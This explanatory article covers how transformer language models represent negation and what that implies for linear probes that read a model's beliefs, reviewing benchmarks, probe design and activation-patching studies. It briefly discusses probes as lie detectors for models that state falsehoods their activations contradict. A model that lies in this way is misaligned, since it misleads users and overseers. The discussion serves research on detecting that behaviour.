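# How transformers represent negation, and what this means for probes that read a model's beliefs

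## What is a belief probe, and why does negation matter to it?

A belief probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether the model treats a statement as true. Researchers build these probes because a model's text may not reflect the information inside it. A model may write a falsehood because it lacks the right information, or even though its activations distinguish the true answer from the false one. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) applies probes to models that play historical figures. A model playing Aristotle will deny that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the paper examines whether the role changes anything besides the output. Other researchers hope to use probes to detect lies, or to get a model's answers to questions whose answers people don't know.

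Negation is one of the simplest tests of such a probe. If "Paris is in France" is true, then "Paris is not in France" is false, so a probe that reads truth should give them opposite readings. Researchers design many probes on the assumption that the model's activations make this possible. Whether they do depends on how a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, computes its activations.

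### From text to activations

A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "Paris is in France." might become five tokens, including the full stop. The model turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for instance, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

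Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens, using several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of their vectors, multiplies it by a matrix learned in training, and adds the result to the token's own vector. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the token's vector.

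Neither block replaces the vector it works on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. If $x_\ell$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is everything that this layer contributes, then

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + F_\ell, \qquad x_L = x_0 + F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_L .$$

A late layer can therefore pick up what an early one added, unless some layer in between has cancelled it.

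Attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activations at "Paris" and "is" are the same at every layer in "Paris is not in France" as in "Paris is in France", because the two sentences do not differ until the third word. Any trace of "not" must be in the activations at "not" itself or at later tokens.

Probes usually read the last token of a statement because it is the only one with access to all of it. The model's prediction of the next token also depends on the final-layer vector at that position. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that the model must therefore move to that position everything relevant to the prediction. This does not guarantee that truth is relevant. A model might continue "Paris is in France" well without evaluating whether it is true.

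Researchers differ on which token's activation to probe. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, use the last word before the full stop. They choose late layers because they think a model probably has to work out a sentence's grammar and meaning before it can judge whether the sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prefer the full stop because the activation at the last word can reflect mainly which word it is. Statements ending in "China", for example, cluster together whether or not they are true.

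### Training and testing a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

To train the probe, a researcher runs labelled statements through the language model, stores one activation for each, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the outputs are close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. This training does not change the language model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers because they take measurements at many places without changing what they measure.

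Researchers usually fit the probe with logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark also use a cruder method, which subtracts the mean activation of the false statements from the mean activation of the true ones. Either way, $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the probe's output depends only on how far an activation lies along it. If true and false statements separate along $w$, it is a truth direction for those statements.

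High accuracy on the training statements means very little. Sturgeon and colleagues train on 800 true and 800 false statements, a fairly typical number, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can split 1,600 points in almost any arrangement according to any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore penalise large weights during training and measure accuracy on held-out statements. A harder test holds out a whole topic, so that a probe trained on cities is tested on chemical elements. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews another check, in which the same kind of probe is trained on randomised labels. If it does well there too, it is memorising, and its accuracy on the real labels reflects the probe more than the model. Linear probes tend to pass this check more easily than complicated ones, which is one reason they are popular. Another is that a powerful enough probe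 might compute the property itself from whatever the activation holds, whereas a weighted sum can do little more than read what the model has already made explicit.

### Reading the output as a belief

If a probe passes all of these tests, its accuracy shows that the activations carry information about truth, but not that the model uses that information. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) stresses this limit for probes in general.

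Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the gap with a stock forecaster whose only source is an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster does very well by reversing each of the uncle's predictions. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not his opinions, which one would learn by watching what he buys. A probe is like the forecaster because training penalises the probe for its errors and does not change the model. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes a related point with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink that the printer had in stock, but it does not represent the ink, since nobody uses that information to navigate.

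Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a probe's output to count as a belief, each a matter of degree. The probe's readings should be accurate on matters where the model ought to be right. They should be coherent, meaning that they respect logic and stay the same when a statement is reworded. They should be uniform, meaning that one method of decoding works across subjects. And the model should use the representation that the probe reads to produce its own output. Negation matters first to coherence. If a probe reports a strong belief that Paris is in France, we should be able to infer a strong disbelief that Paris is not in France.

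Other researchers define belief explicitly. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) says that a model believes whatever a probe with the three outputs "true", "false" and "neither" classifies as true. Under this definition, the probe cannot be wrong about a belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) instead uses behaviour to define a model's "default belief" as the answer that its assistant persona gives consistently, over five samples, when it has no incentive to lie. This provides a standard independent of the probe, but only for questions that the model answers straightforwardly in some context. Sturgeon and colleagues claim less than either paper. They use "belief" as an operational shorthand and grant that their probes may track something related, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. That seems the safest way to use the word.

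### Truth and polarity

In classical logic, negation is an operation on a single statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as toggling the truth value between true and false, so negating a statement twice restores its original value. A statement's polarity depends on its wording: it is negated if it contains the negation word and affirmative if it does not. Truth and polarity vary independently, and statements about the locations of two cities are enough to give an example of all four combinations.

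| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France. | Paris is not in Italy. |
| False | Paris is in Italy. | Paris is not in France. |

A statement and its own negation stand diagonally across from each other. The column gives no hint of the row.

Negation here means explicit negation of a whole sentence with "not", "no" or "never". It excludes prefixes as in "unhappy", near-negative adverbs such as "seldom", and verbs with a negative sense such as "deny". Many of these do not reliably reverse a sentence's truth value. For example, "she is happy" and "she is unhappy" are both false if she is neither. Even "not" can have this problem, since "you must go" and "you must not go" are both false when going is optional. Plain statements about where a city is located avoid it.

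A probe trained only on the left-hand column can score perfectly without any access to truth, by detecting whether the two names belong together. "Paris" goes with "France" but not with "Italy", and that is enough to label affirmative statements of this type. Marks and Tegmark call such a feature "close association" and suggest that a model might well represent it. Levinstein and Herrmann list other features that would work equally well on limited data, including whether a statement is both true and free of negation. Three probes, each built on one of these features, would give the following readings.

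| Statement | Probe for truth | Probe for association | Probe for "true and contains no negation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | true | true |
| Paris is in Italy. | false | false | false |
| Paris is not in Italy. | true | false | false |
| Paris is not in France. | false | true | false |

Affirmative statements of this sort can't distinguish the three, however many a researcher collects. Inserting "not" helps because it reverses a statement's truth value without changing the names or the topic. On a balanced set of negated statements, the first would be right every time, the second would be wrong every time, and the third would be right half the time, because it would call every statement false.

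### Three forms of negation symmetry

"Opposite readings" can mean several things, and the differences matter because a probe may meet one standard and fail another.

The weakest form of negation symmetry requires a probe to put a statement and its negation on opposite sides of the threshold between true and false. The association probe fails even this requirement because it gives "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" the same reading.

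A stricter form concerns the numbers. If $x^+$ is the activation for a statement and $x^-$ the activation for its negation, then

$$p(x^+) + p(x^-) = 1 .$$

Coherent probabilities for a statement and its negation must add up to 1. Readings of 0.9 and 0.4 satisfy the weaker form of this rule because they fall on opposite sides of 0.5, but they add up to 1.3, so they can't both be coherent degrees of belief. Contrast-consistent search, a method for training probes without labels, builds the requirement that the two readings add up to 1 into its training objective.

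Neither form depends on whether the statements are true. A probe can satisfy both perfectly by outputting 1 for every affirmative statement and 0 for every negated one, even though it detects only polarity.

The strongest form of negation symmetry is the claim that a single direction $w$ in the activations, with a single threshold, separates true from false for both polarities, so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for the top row of the four-cell table and negative for the bottom row. This does not entail that a given probe's outputs for a sentence and its negation sum to 1, since outputs of 0.9 and 0.3 would also fit. But multiplying $w$ and $b$ by a large number pushes every output towards 0 or 1, so if such a direction exists, some probe along it gives sums as close to 1 as we like. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an extreme of uniformity in which one direction represents truth for every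 sentence. The strongest form of negation symmetry requires this uniformity only across polarity.

Even that part is demanding. Give each statement two numbers: $a$ is $+1$ if the statement is affirmative and $-1$ if it is negated, and $c$ is $+1$ if the names belong together and $-1$ if they do not. The statement is true exactly when the product $ac$ is $+1$. Suppose that an activation holds $a$ and $c$ along two directions and nothing else of relevance. A linear probe can then compute only $ua + vc + b$ for some weights $u$ and $v$. The two true statements require

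$$u + v + b > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -u - v + b > 0,$$

which add up to $b > 0$. The two false ones require

$$u - v + b < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -u + v + b < 0,$$

which add up to $b < 0$. No weights can do both.

Such an activation would still contain the information about truth. Among affirmative statements, the true ones would lie further along $c$ than the false ones, and among negated statements the order would reverse. This is how a polarity-sensitive truth direction behaves, as opposed to a general one. A second probe for negated statements would recover the information. A single linear probe can sort all four cells, including for cities not in its training data, only if some layer before the probe has already combined the "not" with the rest of the sentence.

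## Do language models misread negated sentences?

If some layer of a model combines "not" with the rest of a sentence, adding "not" should change the model's answers accordingly. Researchers have tested this since 2019 by having models complete sentences, answer questions and judge statements with and without a negation word. Models released before 2024 often gave the same answer either way. Newer models do better but still make some of the same mistakes. Several of the best-known results depend heavily on the design of the test.

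### Filling the gap after "not"

The first tests used BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is a masked language model, which means it is trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. The models described in the last section predict each word using only the words before it. To test BERT, a researcher puts a gap at the end of a sentence and checks which words the model gives the highest probability.

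*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) bases its NEG-88 test on a 1983 study of human readers by Fischler and colleagues. They recorded the N400, an electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, whose size reflects how well the word fits its context. By this measure, "bird" fitted better than "tree" after "A robin is a". It also fitted better after "A robin is not a", even though it makes that sentence false. This doesn't show that the participants misunderstood "not", because the N400 is a fast response that sometimes differs from the expectations people form when they have time to think.

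Ettinger generated 72 simple sentences and compared the probabilities of their true and false endings. Both sizes of BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in every sentence without "not" and in none of the sentences with it. Results were mixed on 16 supplementary sentences, some of which were designed to sound like things people would actually say, for example that quitting smoking is or isn't very easy. When these sentences were negated, the larger BERT favoured the true ending in all of the natural ones and none of the less natural ones. Ettinger suspects that the natural statements are more frequent in the training text.

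Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested this on a much larger scale. They inserted negation words into LAMA, a collection of factual sentences with a gap for the answer, to produce 42,867 negated versions. The correct answers to "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" should differ, so a model that gives the same top answer to both gets at least one wrong. The larger BERT model gave the same top answer for 31% of the common-sense questions and 54% of the questions about many-to-many relations. It gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "Birds cannot" than after "Birds can". The overlap was only 0.3% for dates of birth, but the answers to those negated questions were often nonsense, so low overlap doesn't prove that the model understood the negation.

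Kassner and Schütze also ran a control that is more informative than the overlap figures. They compared pairs of affirmative questions about different subjects, such as where Einstein and Newton were born. For most types of question, changing the subject altered BERT's ranking of possible answers more than inserting "not" did.

Kassner and Schütze then trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus in which half of the sentences were negated. The corpus had 200 subjects in ten groups and 20 adjectives in opposite pairs. If the members of a group were good, then "x is good" and "x is not bad" were both true of each member. The training data included both affirmative and negated sentences for 70% of the subjects, but only one kind for the rest, so the model had to infer the other. It completed about 90% of the training sentences correctly, but only 20% of the new ones. Kassner and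 Schütze suspect that BERT handles negation poorly because negated sentences are rare in ordinary text. Rarity can't explain this failure, because half of the sentences in the artificial corpus were negated.

After the researchers further trained the same model to classify sentences as true or false, it classified every unseen sentence correctly. This matters for probes because it shows how much a model can learn from labels during training. A probe avoids this difficulty only because training it doesn't change the model.

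### Too many right answers

"A robin is not a ___" is a bad test because it has a huge number of true completions. If a model gives 95% of its probability to true completions, spread evenly over 1,000 nouns, and 1% to "bird", each true completion gets only 0.095%, about a tenth of what "bird" gets. The model fails if judged by its top answer, even though it would complete the sentence truthfully 95% of the time. Ettinger called such contexts "highly unconstraining" and for that reason did not score BERT's top answers on them.

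Comparing only "bird" and "tree" removes the arithmetic problem but leaves another. People tend to deny things that someone might otherwise believe, so they rarely write that a robin is not a tree. A model that predicts text may therefore be right to expect "bird" more than "tree" after "not", whatever its activations contain. Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) make this objection to the earlier work in *Context Matters*. "Birds cannot fly" is false as a general claim, but people do write it, for instance about ostriches or in a multiple-choice exam, and a model given only that sentence cannot tell which context it comes from.

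A typical item in their own test would be "Maria is a nurse who doesn't like to sing. However, she does like to ___", where the first sentence rules out one answer and permits almost any other. To make the excluded verb a likely answer, they had each model predict what a person with that name and profession likes to do, then negated its top prediction or a lower-ranked one. The best model was a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with some additional training on negated sentences. It repeated the verb in about 8% of cases when the first sentence was negated and in about 52% when it wasn't. The rate after negation rose to almost 14% when the excluded verb was the model's top prediction. Still, a model that ignored negation could not produce such a gap unless something else differed between the two sets of sentences.

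Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, point out that the affirmative items in the earlier experiment also used a different verb phrase ("tries to" instead of "doesn't like to") and different connecting words. When they repeated part of the experiment, small changes of wording had large effects. If the second sentence contained "really does like to", the larger BERT repeated the verb in 100% of affirmative cases and 96% of negated ones, so it showed almost no sensitivity to negation. They also object that the original scoring gave a model credit for avoiding the excluded verb even when it would not have chosen that verb in the affirmative version.

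Kletz and colleagues therefore kept only items in which the model repeats the verb, such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___". They then negated the first sentence, the second, or both. "Smoke" is contradictory when one sentence is negated but natural when both are, so a model that simply avoids nearby words after any "not" will fail the double version. Another control replaced the negation with "very". Of the four models tested, only the large RoBERTa behaved roughly as expected. The larger BERT passed the basic test but failed the controls. All four, including RoBERTa, still ranked the contradictory verb first in a significant number of cases.

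The early conclusion that masked models ignore negation was too strong, but the reply to it somewhat overstated how well they handle negation. At least one masked model was sensitive to "not" when the context made clear what the word excluded, although not reliably.

### Larger models, lower scores

By 2023 researchers had turned to generative models, which predict the next token. Ordinary benchmarks showed little about how these models handled negation. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) examined eight corpora for six popular tasks and concluded that the corpora barely covered negation. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reported that models struggled with negation and often got worse at it as they grew, although larger models do better at most tasks.

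*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested several generations of models on six benchmarks. One benchmark gives a model a sentence such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" and measures how much of the weight on its top guesses falls on a list of wrong answers, including "painkiller" and "medicine". Within the GPT-Neo family, the smallest model did best. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 0.083, where lower is better, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 0.172. But like the robin test, this one allows too many true completions, and a larger model has learned more about ibuprofen, so it has more associated words to produce.

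The other benchmarks have fixed answers and give clearer results. In one, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another when at least one of them contains "not". On the two-answer version, GPT-3 scored 53%, close to chance, while InstructGPT, a post-trained version of GPT-3, scored 77%. InstructGPT's score rose to 81% when the prompt mentioned that the question involved negation. Post-training did not help with every type of inference, however. "The man does not own a dog" doesn't imply that he owns no mammal, and on inferences of this type InstructGPT scored 47%, slightly below GPT-3. Truong and colleagues add that ChatGPT did well on difficult examples in a small trial, so they did not expect all their findings to hold for newer models.

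*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) argues that more capable models do worse on negated questions because they get better at the original question and answer that one instead. The paper introduces NeQA, a set of 1,718 negated questions with two possible answers each, and examines how scores change with model size on 100 of them. Without worked examples, the four sizes of GPT-3 scored 54%, 54%, 36% and 33%, from smallest to largest. On the same questions without the negation, they scored 44%, 47%, 61% and 76%.

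A simplified version of the argument needs only two numbers. Let $p$ be a model's accuracy on the affirmative questions, and let $q$ be the share of negated questions on which it reverses its answer as it should. If these are independent, its accuracy on negated questions is

$$A = qp + (1-q)(1-p) .$$

Differentiating with respect to $p$ gives $2q - 1$, so learning more about the world lowers a model's score on negated questions if it reverses fewer than half of its answers, and raises the score if it reverses more than half. For the largest GPT-3, $p = 0.76$ and $A = 0.33$ imply that $q$ was about 0.17. A later post-trained model in the same series scored 95% on the affirmative questions and 71% on the negated ones, which implies that $q$ was about 0.73. When given a few worked examples that spelled out the reasoning, it scored 98% on the negated questions.

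Zhang and colleagues separately measured how well models tell a negated question from its original, and found that this ability stays flat as models grow and then rises steeply. A model family's scores on negated questions go down with size, go up, or fall and then recover, depending on whether its models lie before, after or across this rise. A simulation with sentiment classification suggests that the amount of negation in the training data shifts the turning point. Larger models did worse when 0.01% of the training examples were negated, and better when 1% were. Those examples were labeled, so this doesn't contradict what Kassner and Schütze found when BERT only had to predict words.

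### Answering "false" to anything negated

Another study from 2023 comes closest to the task of a truth probe, because it asks models whether statements are true. García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, in *This is not a Dataset* (2023), generated 381,300 sentences from WordNet, a database of word meanings. About two thirds of them are negated. False sentences come from swapping in an unrelated word, so most of the sentences fall into the four combinations of truth and polarity. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each combination, with a typical sentence. (A small group of sentences about opposites follows a different pattern.)

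| Typical sentence | Correct answer | LLaMA-65B (base) | Vicuna-13B (post-trained) | Flan-T5-XXL (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills are commonly part of birds. | true | 96.3 | 83.1 | 86.1 |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies. | false | 1.3 | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Bills are never part of human bodies. | true | 99.3 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Bills are never part of birds. | false | 3.1 | 85.1 | 96.1 |

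LLaMA-65B answered "true" to nearly everything. The two post-trained models did much better, except in the third row. They could tell true affirmative statements from false ones, but they called almost every negated statement false. Their answers follow the feature "true and contains no negation", one of the features that Levinstein and Herrmann warned probe builders could be mistaken for truth. These models would have scored very well on a test that used only negations of true statements, because "false" is the correct answer for all of them.

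Two native speakers agreed with the labels about 90% of the time but found most of the sentences implausible as English. Their oddness probably didn't cause the models' errors, since the affirmative sentences are just as odd.

García-Ferrero and colleagues then trained Vicuna on 268,505 of the sentences, which raised its accuracy on new ones to 95.7%. The improvement depended on which kinds of negation the training included. After training on affirmative sentences alone, Vicuna got about 96% of those right but only 6% to 7% of the negated ones, because it gave the same label whether or not the negation was there. When examples that negate a whole clause were added, accuracy was still only 35% on sentences like "Bricks are made of clay in no context", where the negation is in a phrase at the end. The perfect score of Kassner and Schütze's retrained BERT seems to have resulted from its very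 limited data, in which "not" always appeared in the same place.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

All of the models described so far are out of date, and most recent benchmarks test something narrower than whether models understand "not". Thunder-NUBench (2025) requires a model to pick out the real negation of a sentence from others that resemble it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differs greatly depending on whether a prefix or the word "not" expresses the negation, even when the content is identical. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports better results for negation by prefix or suffix. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses rules to negate existing benchmark questions, and a later section covers its results.

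The most detailed recent test of consistency, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, 30 times in each wording. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The model is given either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store" and must agree or disagree. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the rates at which it agrees with the two proposals, a consistent model should satisfy $p_0 + p_1 = 1$. This is the numerical form of negation symmetry from the last section, applied to answers instead of probe readings.

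Their Negation Sensitivity Index first converts every answer into endorsing or rejecting the action, so disagreeing with "should not" counts as endorsing the action. The index is the difference between the highest and lowest endorsement rates across wordings. For the simple pair, it equals $|p_0 + p_1 - 1|$. The published ranking also covers two longer wordings, which add a goal and a condition, so it measures more than negation. On the simple pair, the groups compare as follows.

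| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (1 to 4 billion parameters) | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Eight US commercial models | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Four models from Chinese companies | 0.37 | 0.79 | 1.16 |

The small models agreed with both at nearly the same rate, as if "not" weren't there. The commercial ones came much closer to 1, though the averages hide some large failures. In the robbery case, the US models agreed with "should" 40% of the time and with "should not" 2%. Over all four wordings, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest index, about 0.18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest of the commercial models, at 0.71. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without its reasoning mode and 0.20 with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, so these figures don't describe the best public models of late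 2026.

The answers may not describe moral opinions either. A model could consistently reject both "should" and "should not", as it could with "must" and "must not", but of 198 answers that two people coded by hand, only one treated the action as permissible but not required. A bigger problem is that the instructions did not define "disagree", so a model's "disagree" in response to "He should not rob the store" may express disapproval of the robbery. Elkins and Chun found that 39 of the 102 answers counted as endorsements did not endorse the action, and in 25 of those the model's stated reasons opposed it. The format also makes each model give its verdict before its reasons. By the human coding, endorsement went from 34% with "should" to 26% with "should not", a far smaller change than the raw answers suggest for the small models. The models are inconsistent, but much of the inconsistency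 is between a model's one-word verdict and its own explanation.

### From wrong answers to activations

A model can get a negated statement wrong in several ways. The activations at the last token may contain no information about the "not". They may represent the negation and the rest of the statement without combining them, like the activation in the last section that held polarity and association along separate directions. Or the model may compute the right truth value somewhere but still answer wrongly because a familiar association has a stronger effect on the output. A probe would find something different in each case, even though the model's answer is the same.

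For masked models, there is evidence against the first possibility. As Kletz and colleagues recount, Celikkanat and colleagues found in 2020 that the activations for a negated verb, its subject and its object all contain traces of the negation. Later work found these traces to be stronger for words within the negation's scope than for words outside it. The activations therefore encode polarity, but this doesn't show that the model distinguishes true negated statements from false ones.

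Accuracy also ignores the size of an effect. If "bird" is 400 times as probable as "tree" after "A robin is a" and three times as probable after "A robin is not a", the second answer counts as wrong, even though "not" has removed nearly all of the preference. Something like this seems to be common in real models, since *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found low accuracy on negated prompts together with a consistent shift in the right direction. Scores well below chance are also informative. A model that gets 33% on questions with two answers, where guessing would get about 50%, has information about the affirmative question but uses it the wrong way round.

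Correct answers need the same caution. Flan-T5 correctly labeled 96% of the negations of true statements as false, but a rule that labeled every sentence containing "never" as false would have scored even higher.

When a model misjudges negated statements, a probe's errors on them are hard to interpret. Suppose a probe on Vicuna classifies "Paris is not in Italy" as false. The probe may have missed a truth value that the activations contain, or it may have correctly read that the model treats negated statements as false. We can't tell which from Vicuna's answers, because they would be wrong in both cases. It is better to test probes on a model that judges negated statements correctly, because a probe that disagrees with that model has at least failed to read the judgment behind its answers.

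## How does a transformer combine "not" with the words it negates?

To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" correctly, a model has to combine "not" with "amphibian", because neither word alone indicates a correct answer. The two words begin as vectors at separate positions, so attention must bring them together, and a later step must turn the pair into a preference for "dog" over "frog". Researchers look for these steps with probes and with interventions, which change an activation and measure the effect on the output.

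### Traces of "not" in BERT and RoBERTa

Early work of this kind used BERT and RoBERTa, where attention runs in both directions, so "not" can affect the activation of any token in its sentence. Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, trained classifiers to detect this effect. Each classifier received the activation of one random token other than "not" and predicted whether the sentence contained "not". Accuracy ranged from 72% to 77% across four models.

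They then compared tokens inside the negation's scope, the part of the sentence whose truth value "not" reverses, with tokens outside it. In "I don't know anyone here, I must leave", "anyone" is inside the scope and "leave" is outside. At the same distance from "not", accuracy was 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points higher for tokens inside the scope. This gap may not mean that the models represent what "not" applies to, because "not" seems to leave the same kind of information in nearby tokens as any other word does. In a control experiment, classifiers trained to detect "often", "big", "house" or "wrote" in RoBERTa did about as well, and they were also 1.1 to 5.5 points more accurate when the token came from the same clause as the word.

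Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tested whether a model applies "not" to other words. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The children are not holding plants" implies that they are not holding flowers. Without "not", the implication runs the other way, from flowers to plants. A BERT model trained on an ordinary inference dataset got 94.4% of the affirmative examples right but only 2.2% of the negated ones, where guessing would get 50%. It used the relation between words like "plants" and "flowers" but almost always ignored "not". After further training on negated examples, it got 90% of them right, even with word pairs that had not appeared under negation in training.

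Geiger and colleagues suspected that the retrained model first determined which of the two words was more general, then reversed the result if the sentences contained "not". Probes could read the relation between the words from 34 of the 36 activations tested, so probing could not show where the model used it. To find out, the researchers copied an activation from the model's run on one example into its run on another, a method now known as activation patching. If the activation holds the relation between the words, the copy should flip the model's answer exactly when the two examples have opposite relations.

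Geiger and colleagues tried about 7 million such copies at one position in the third layer, one for every pair of examples. The largest group in which every copy had the predicted effect contained 98 examples, and others contained 63, 47 and 37. Groups this large would almost never arise by chance. Still, 98 is less than 4% of the 2,678 examples, and they had trained the model on this task. The result shows that a transformer can learn to compute an unnegated relation and reverse it later, but not whether ordinary pretraining teaches a model to do so.

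### Where negation acts in GPT-2 Small

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, applied activation patching to GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They wrote 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates, with seven forms of negation. For each pair, they compared the probability of the same target word $t$ after the affirmative beginning $a$ and after the negated beginning $n$:

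$$\text{NES} = \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid n).$$

They call this the Negation Effect Score. They then ran the model on the negated beginning, but replaced the attention output at its last token with the output from the affirmative run, first one layer at a time and then one head at a time. Replacing the output of layer 4 or layer 5 changed the score most. The most influential heads were mainly in layers 4 to 6, and head 11 of layer 5 and head 4 of layer 4 ranked near the top.

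Al Mofael and colleagues tested these heads by setting their outputs to zero. On sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", this raised the score for all five forms of negation they tried. Zeroing randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The important heads therefore seem to be in the middle of the network, at least for these templates.

The heads' role is much less clear, because the paper's interpretation of the score is hard to accept. A positive score means that the target became less likely after negation, which is the right response if the target is "Paris" and the sentence begins "The capital of France is not". The paper counts this as a failure, so it reports that GPT-2 fails on all of the sentences about capitals. The mean score on those sentences is 2.04, which means that negation made the target about eight times less likely.

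The patching results are also puzzling. If every activation in the negated run were replaced with its counterpart from the affirmative run, the two runs would give the same probabilities and the score would be zero. The ability sentences averaged 0.96 before patching, so replacing some of the activations should lower the score. Replacing the selected heads' outputs raised it instead. Al Mofael and colleagues conclude that these heads carry evidence for the affirmative reading, but by their formula, the target's probability moved further from its value in the affirmative run.

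The effects were also tiny on xNot360, a separate set of 360 more natural sentence pairs. Zeroing eight heads lowered the mean score from 0.762 to 0.755, whereas it had raised the score on the ability sentences. Inserting the heads' outputs from affirmative sentences brought the score to 0.764. Differences of this size change a word's probability by less than 1%. The study roughly locates negation in one small model but provides little information about how the model computes it.

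### Why adding a "not" vector is not enough

Perhaps the simplest way for a model to handle "not" is to add the same vector to the vector for whatever follows. Models do appear to make a consistent shift of this kind. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines systems that match text to images by comparing their vectors. Inserting "not" moved the text vector in a similar direction for different concepts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 between the shifts (1 is the same direction, 0 is unrelated). *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* found a shared shift at the last token in Gemma 3 12B, with an average similarity of 0.853. This shift reached the last token mainly through other tokens in the prompt.

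Yet the image-matching systems still fail on negation, and a fixed shift can't negate concepts on its own, for the same reason that a linear probe can't compute truth from separate directions for polarity and association. Let $n$ be the vector for "not", and let $d$ be a direction such that a vector's dot product with $d$ measures how strongly the model favours the answer "solid" over "gas". Adding $n$ changes this dot product by $d \cdot n$ whatever the concept, but negation has to raise it for "gas" and lower it for "solid". A fixed shift also fails on double negation, because adding $n$ twice moves the vector by $2n$ when it should return to where it started.

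Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, reached a similar conclusion four years before the first transformer. In the kind of model they studied, every word has a vector $v$ for its content and a matrix $M$ for its effect on other words, and two words $a$ and $b$ combine as

$$v_{ab} = M_a v_b + M_b v_a .$$

They wanted "not blue" to remain a colour, so negation should preserve the entries of a vector that give its domain, such as colour, and reverse the entries that specify which colour it is. They also wanted negation to shrink the reversed entries by a factor $\mu$ between 0 and 1, because "not bad" is weaker praise than "good". For this to work with any word that follows, "not" must act only as an operation on that word, with no content of its own. Its content vector must therefore be zero, and its matrix must multiply the domain entries by 1 and the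 others by $-\mu$.

A transformer can carry out such an operation because it does more than add vectors. For example, a unit in the feed-forward block can compute $\max(0,\, N + G - 1)$, where $N$ is 1 if the activation carries "not" and 0 otherwise, and $G$ is the same for "gas". The result is 1 only when both are present, so the unit can add a vector for "solid" only then. An attention head can also combine the two, because it multiplies each vector by a weight that depends on the activations, so "not" can strengthen or weaken the head's effect on the word that follows. A fixed "not" vector may be a useful label for later components to act on, even though adding it doesn't negate anything.

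### Suppression and construction

*How Language Models Process Negation* sets out two hypotheses about how those later components process a phrase of the form "X that is not Y". The first is suppression, in which the model promotes words that fit X and then demotes the ones with property Y. In our example, it would promote animals in general, then demote "frog", "toad" and "newt". The second is construction, in which the model builds a vector for "not Y" as a whole, which works together with X to promote correct answers. The vector for "not a gas" might resemble the one for "solid" or "liquid".

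Both procedures can produce the same answer, but only construction needs an activation that represents "not Y", which a probe could read.

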